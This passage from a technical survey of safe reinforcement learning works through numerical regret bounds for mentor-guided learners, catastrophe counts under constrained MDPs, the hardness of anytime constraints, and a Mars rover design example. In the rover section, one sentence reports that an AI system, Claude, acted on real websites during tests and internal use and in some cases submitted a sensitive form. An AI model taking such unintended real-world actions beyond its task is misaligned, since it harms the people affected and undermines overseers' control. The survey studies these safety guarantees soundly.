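The bound on average regret is nearly equal to the bound on total added risk, because the proof multiplies the risk by T to bound total regret, and averaging divides by T again. When the bound on average regret is 0.1, the theorem still allows about a 10% chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

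### The price of each hypothesis

Consider Kosoy's bound for a small problem with ten hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes an optimal action with probability ε = 0.1. Let W + 1 be 10, where W measures how much reward a repairable mistake can lose. The bound is then

(10⁶ · ln 10 · (10 + 2) · 10 · (1 − γ))^(1/4).

It reaches 0.1 when 1 − γ is about 4 × 10^−13. The effective horizon is then about 3 × 10^12 steps, or 90,000 years at one step per second. Queries are a tiny share of these steps. By the same rough calculation, the chance of more than 5 million queries is at most 0.2.

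The horizon is this long mostly because the guarantee requires low regret under every hypothesis. Kosoy derives the worst-case bound by multiplying the average regret over the N hypotheses by N, and the horizon depends on the inverse fourth power of the regret. A designer who considers the ten hypotheses equally likely and wants an average regret of 0.1 across them needs a horizon 10,000 times shorter, about 300 million steps, or nine years at one step per second.

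In the worst-case version, doubling the number of hypotheses makes the horizon at least 64 times longer, so it is worth excluding hypotheses before the run, for example by testing components separately.

### How many catastrophes a strict constraint can permit

For a hard constraint, regret of order √K/ρ means that the average regret per episode reaches 0.1 after about 100/ρ² episodes. (The other term, 1/(dρ), takes longer to average out only if the input margin d is less than a tenth of the Slater margin ρ.)

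Suppose the cost is the probability of catastrophe and the safest policy has zero cost, so ρ equals the threshold α. The constraint then permits α expected catastrophes per episode, or 100/α over 100/α² episodes. For α = 0.001, that is 100,000 expected catastrophes. This total is inferred from worst-case rates and is not a prediction. If even the safest policy carried some risk, ρ would be smaller and the run longer, so this is the most favourable case for a given α.

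The omitted factors could make the run even longer. The leading term of the full bound is H³S√(AK)/ρ, up to logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ρ = 0.001, this term, averaged over the K episodes, falls to a tenth of the maximum reward per episode only after 4 × 10^14 episodes, compared with 10^8 in the rough calculation.

However, the dependence on ρ may be stronger than necessary for rare catastrophes. Zuo and Stradi prove that √K/ρ is unavoidable using examples with a cost threshold of 1/2, where costs vary widely from one trial to the next. A catastrophe with probability α has a much lower variance, about α. Repeating their argument with this variance gives a lower bound of only √(K/α). The average regret would then reach 0.1 after 100/α episodes, with about 100 catastrophes permitted. That is roughly the number a learner would have to observe to estimate their frequency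 to within 10%. The bound for MA-OPS doesn't use this lower variance, so the number of catastrophes permitted before average regret reaches 0.1 could lie anywhere between 100 and 100,000.

A guarantee that allows violations may permit fewer catastrophes in total than a hard constraint. OptCMDP's regret and positive violation are both of order √K. By these rates, its average regret reaches 0.1 after 100 episodes, during which the theorem allows about 10 expected catastrophes. That is an average risk of 10% per episode, while the hard constraint limits the risk to 0.1% in every episode. If each episode is a different patient, the hard constraint protects the first patients but slows learning for everyone after them.

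### What it takes to compute a policy

The time to solve a linear program grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, but the learner may have to solve many programs. If each took a minute, solving one in each of 10^8 episodes would take 190 years. MA-OPS solves fewer while it searches for a better baseline, because it solves a new program only after an episode that runs the policy under test. With d = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the search takes on the order of 10,000 episodes but solves only about 100 programs.

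Linear programming can find the best policy under a limit on expected cost, provided that the policy may choose actions at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives a reason to avoid such policies, which is that people don't want a self-driving car to change lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under such a limit is NP-hard, and that policy can yield less reward than the best randomized one, as in the gambling example.

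Constraints that must hold with certainty are also harder. An almost-sure constraint requires that the total cost at the end of an episode never exceeds a budget. An anytime constraint requires this at every moment, which matters if later actions can reduce the total. For example, a car can refuel at the next station, but it must not run out of fuel on the way there.

Suppose a rover has 8 units of energy and can perform any of three experiments.

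| Experiment | Energy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

If only the expected energy use has to stay within 8 units, the best policy always performs A and B and adds C with probability 1/5. It earns 10.2 on average, but one run in five would need 12 units and drain the battery. The best policy that never exceeds the budget performs A and C and earns 10.

Choosing the best set of experiments is a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. With 60 experiments, there are about 10^18 possible sets. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) uses this connection to prove that solving problems with anytime constraints is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Random policies do not help, because for every random policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much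 and never has a higher cost.

Some of these problems are still practical to solve despite these results. McMahan and Zhu add the cost so far to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. In the example, energy use can have only nine values, from 0 to 8, so the MDP becomes at most nine times as large. The difficulty arises when costs need high precision, since energy measured to a millionth of a unit could have 8 million values.

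For a single budget, McMahan avoids this problem by calculating the least cost at which a policy can secure each level of reward, and rounding the reward levels instead of the costs. The resulting policy never exceeds the budget, earns nearly the most reward possible, and takes polynomial time to compute. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two budgets, such as energy and data storage, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

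Planning around a forbidden state is still computationally easy in a known environment. If entering the state has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, keeping the expected cost at 0 is the same as never entering the state, so this is a special case of planning with a limit on expected cost. A lack of evidence, rather than of computing power, stops a learner with a threshold of zero.

A designer may also want to limit the remaining risk from every state, not just from the start of an episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this can be NP-hard when costs are discounted and the policy must be stationary, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. Even finding a policy within some fixed error of the best one is hard. The step-wise limits in SVAE are easier to handle because they apply only to the cost of the next action, so one backward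 pass finds the safe actions.

A cap on the chance of ever entering a trap is easier to handle than it may seem, because it can be written as a limit on a long-run average. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) explains that the chance of ending in a set of states the learner cannot leave equals the long-run average of a signal that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. If 5% of runs end in the trap, the average is 0.05. But the paper's algorithm needs samples of every action in every state, including fatal ones, so it suits a simulator but not the only copy of a machine.

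### Computing with hypotheses and lists of policies

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian learners need a posterior distribution, which is intractable to compute without strong assumptions. With Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses, each step takes only modest computation. The steps that take the most come after the learner has dropped the sampled hypothesis. It may then have to check each of the A actions against each of the N hypotheses, which takes up to N · A comparisons.

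A modern computer could handle a million hypotheses if each planning problem is small, but this algorithm's regret bound would become useless long before the hardware reached its limit. Going from ten hypotheses to a million lengthens the horizon in the earlier example from about 10^12 steps to 10^43. For the pessimistic agent, the hardware would be the first limit, because its safety bound depends only on the prior probability of one of the models, not on how many there are.

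In the method of Plaut and colleagues, the weighted vote over policies takes most of the computation. For T = 10,000, the list of policies can contain about 400,000 entries if the VC dimension is 1, which is manageable, but about 170 billion if it is 2. They mention existing techniques that avoid writing out the whole list, but leave applying them to this method to future work.

### Choosing a guarantee for a rover

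Suppose a rover has to make 10,000 moves on another planet in 100 days. A human operator can answer 20 queries a day, or 2,000 in total.

**Are resets real?** Nobody can put an overturned rover back on its wheels, so the episodic guarantees do not apply. They would apply in a simulator, but only to the simulated rover. A designer should also check whether the outside world resets along with the learner. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's AI system, Claude, acted on real websites during tests and ordinary internal use, in some cases submitting a sensitive form. The cases had minimal real-world impact, but restarting a test does not withdraw a form that has already been submitted.

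**Is a safe policy known?** The rover can safely stand still. This earns no reward, and the algorithms that improve on a safe baseline need resets, but it lets the rover wait for an answer. A car in fast traffic can't wait, so it could use the same method only if its driver could take over immediately.

**Can danger be predicted from similarity?** The danger from slopes can be. If engineers can justify a limit on how fast the slope changes, SafeMDP can certify new ground without any queries. Loose sand under a firm crust may show no sign of danger until the wheels sink, so the rover must either get help with the sand or stay on ground where sand cannot occur.

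The operator can serve as a mentor only if a trained person can see the sand in the camera images. If so, two methods have regret bounds. Kosoy's learner could eventually drive better than the operator. But with ten hypotheses, the earlier values and a horizon of 10,000 steps, its bound on normalized regret is about 13. Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run this short. The learner that asks for help in unfamiliar states can at best match the operator, but its bound may be informative.

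**How many queries are affordable?** Suppose the operator's rule is as simple as in the gauge example, with two actions and L = 1. If the learner makes k random queries and uses a distance threshold of ε, the total added risk is at most ε · 10,000/k. It needs about k queries for learning the rule and up to about 2/ε^n for covering the state space. With a budget of 2,000, the best division gives these results:

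| What the learner measures | Random queries k | Threshold ε | Bound on added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Two quantities | 1,333 | 0.055 | 0.4 |
| Three quantities | 1,500 | 0.16 | More than 1 |

The designer should therefore look for a single measurement that indicates how dangerous the sand is, such as a score calculated from the images. With one measurement, the standard settings would use only about 1,200 queries but allow an added risk of 0.1, so it makes sense to use the whole query budget to lower that risk. If no single measurement is good enough, the assumption of local generalization fails and the figure of 0.02 has no basis.

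Records of the operator's earlier drives might reduce the number of queries. Plaut and colleagues expect that such data could remove the need to cover the whole state space during the run and greatly improve the bounds, but have not proved a theorem for this case.

The alternative is to let the operator choose every move. At 20 answers a day, 10,000 moves would take 500 days instead of 100. The designer has to decide whether saving 400 days is worth up to a 2% higher chance of losing the rover than if the operator chose every move.
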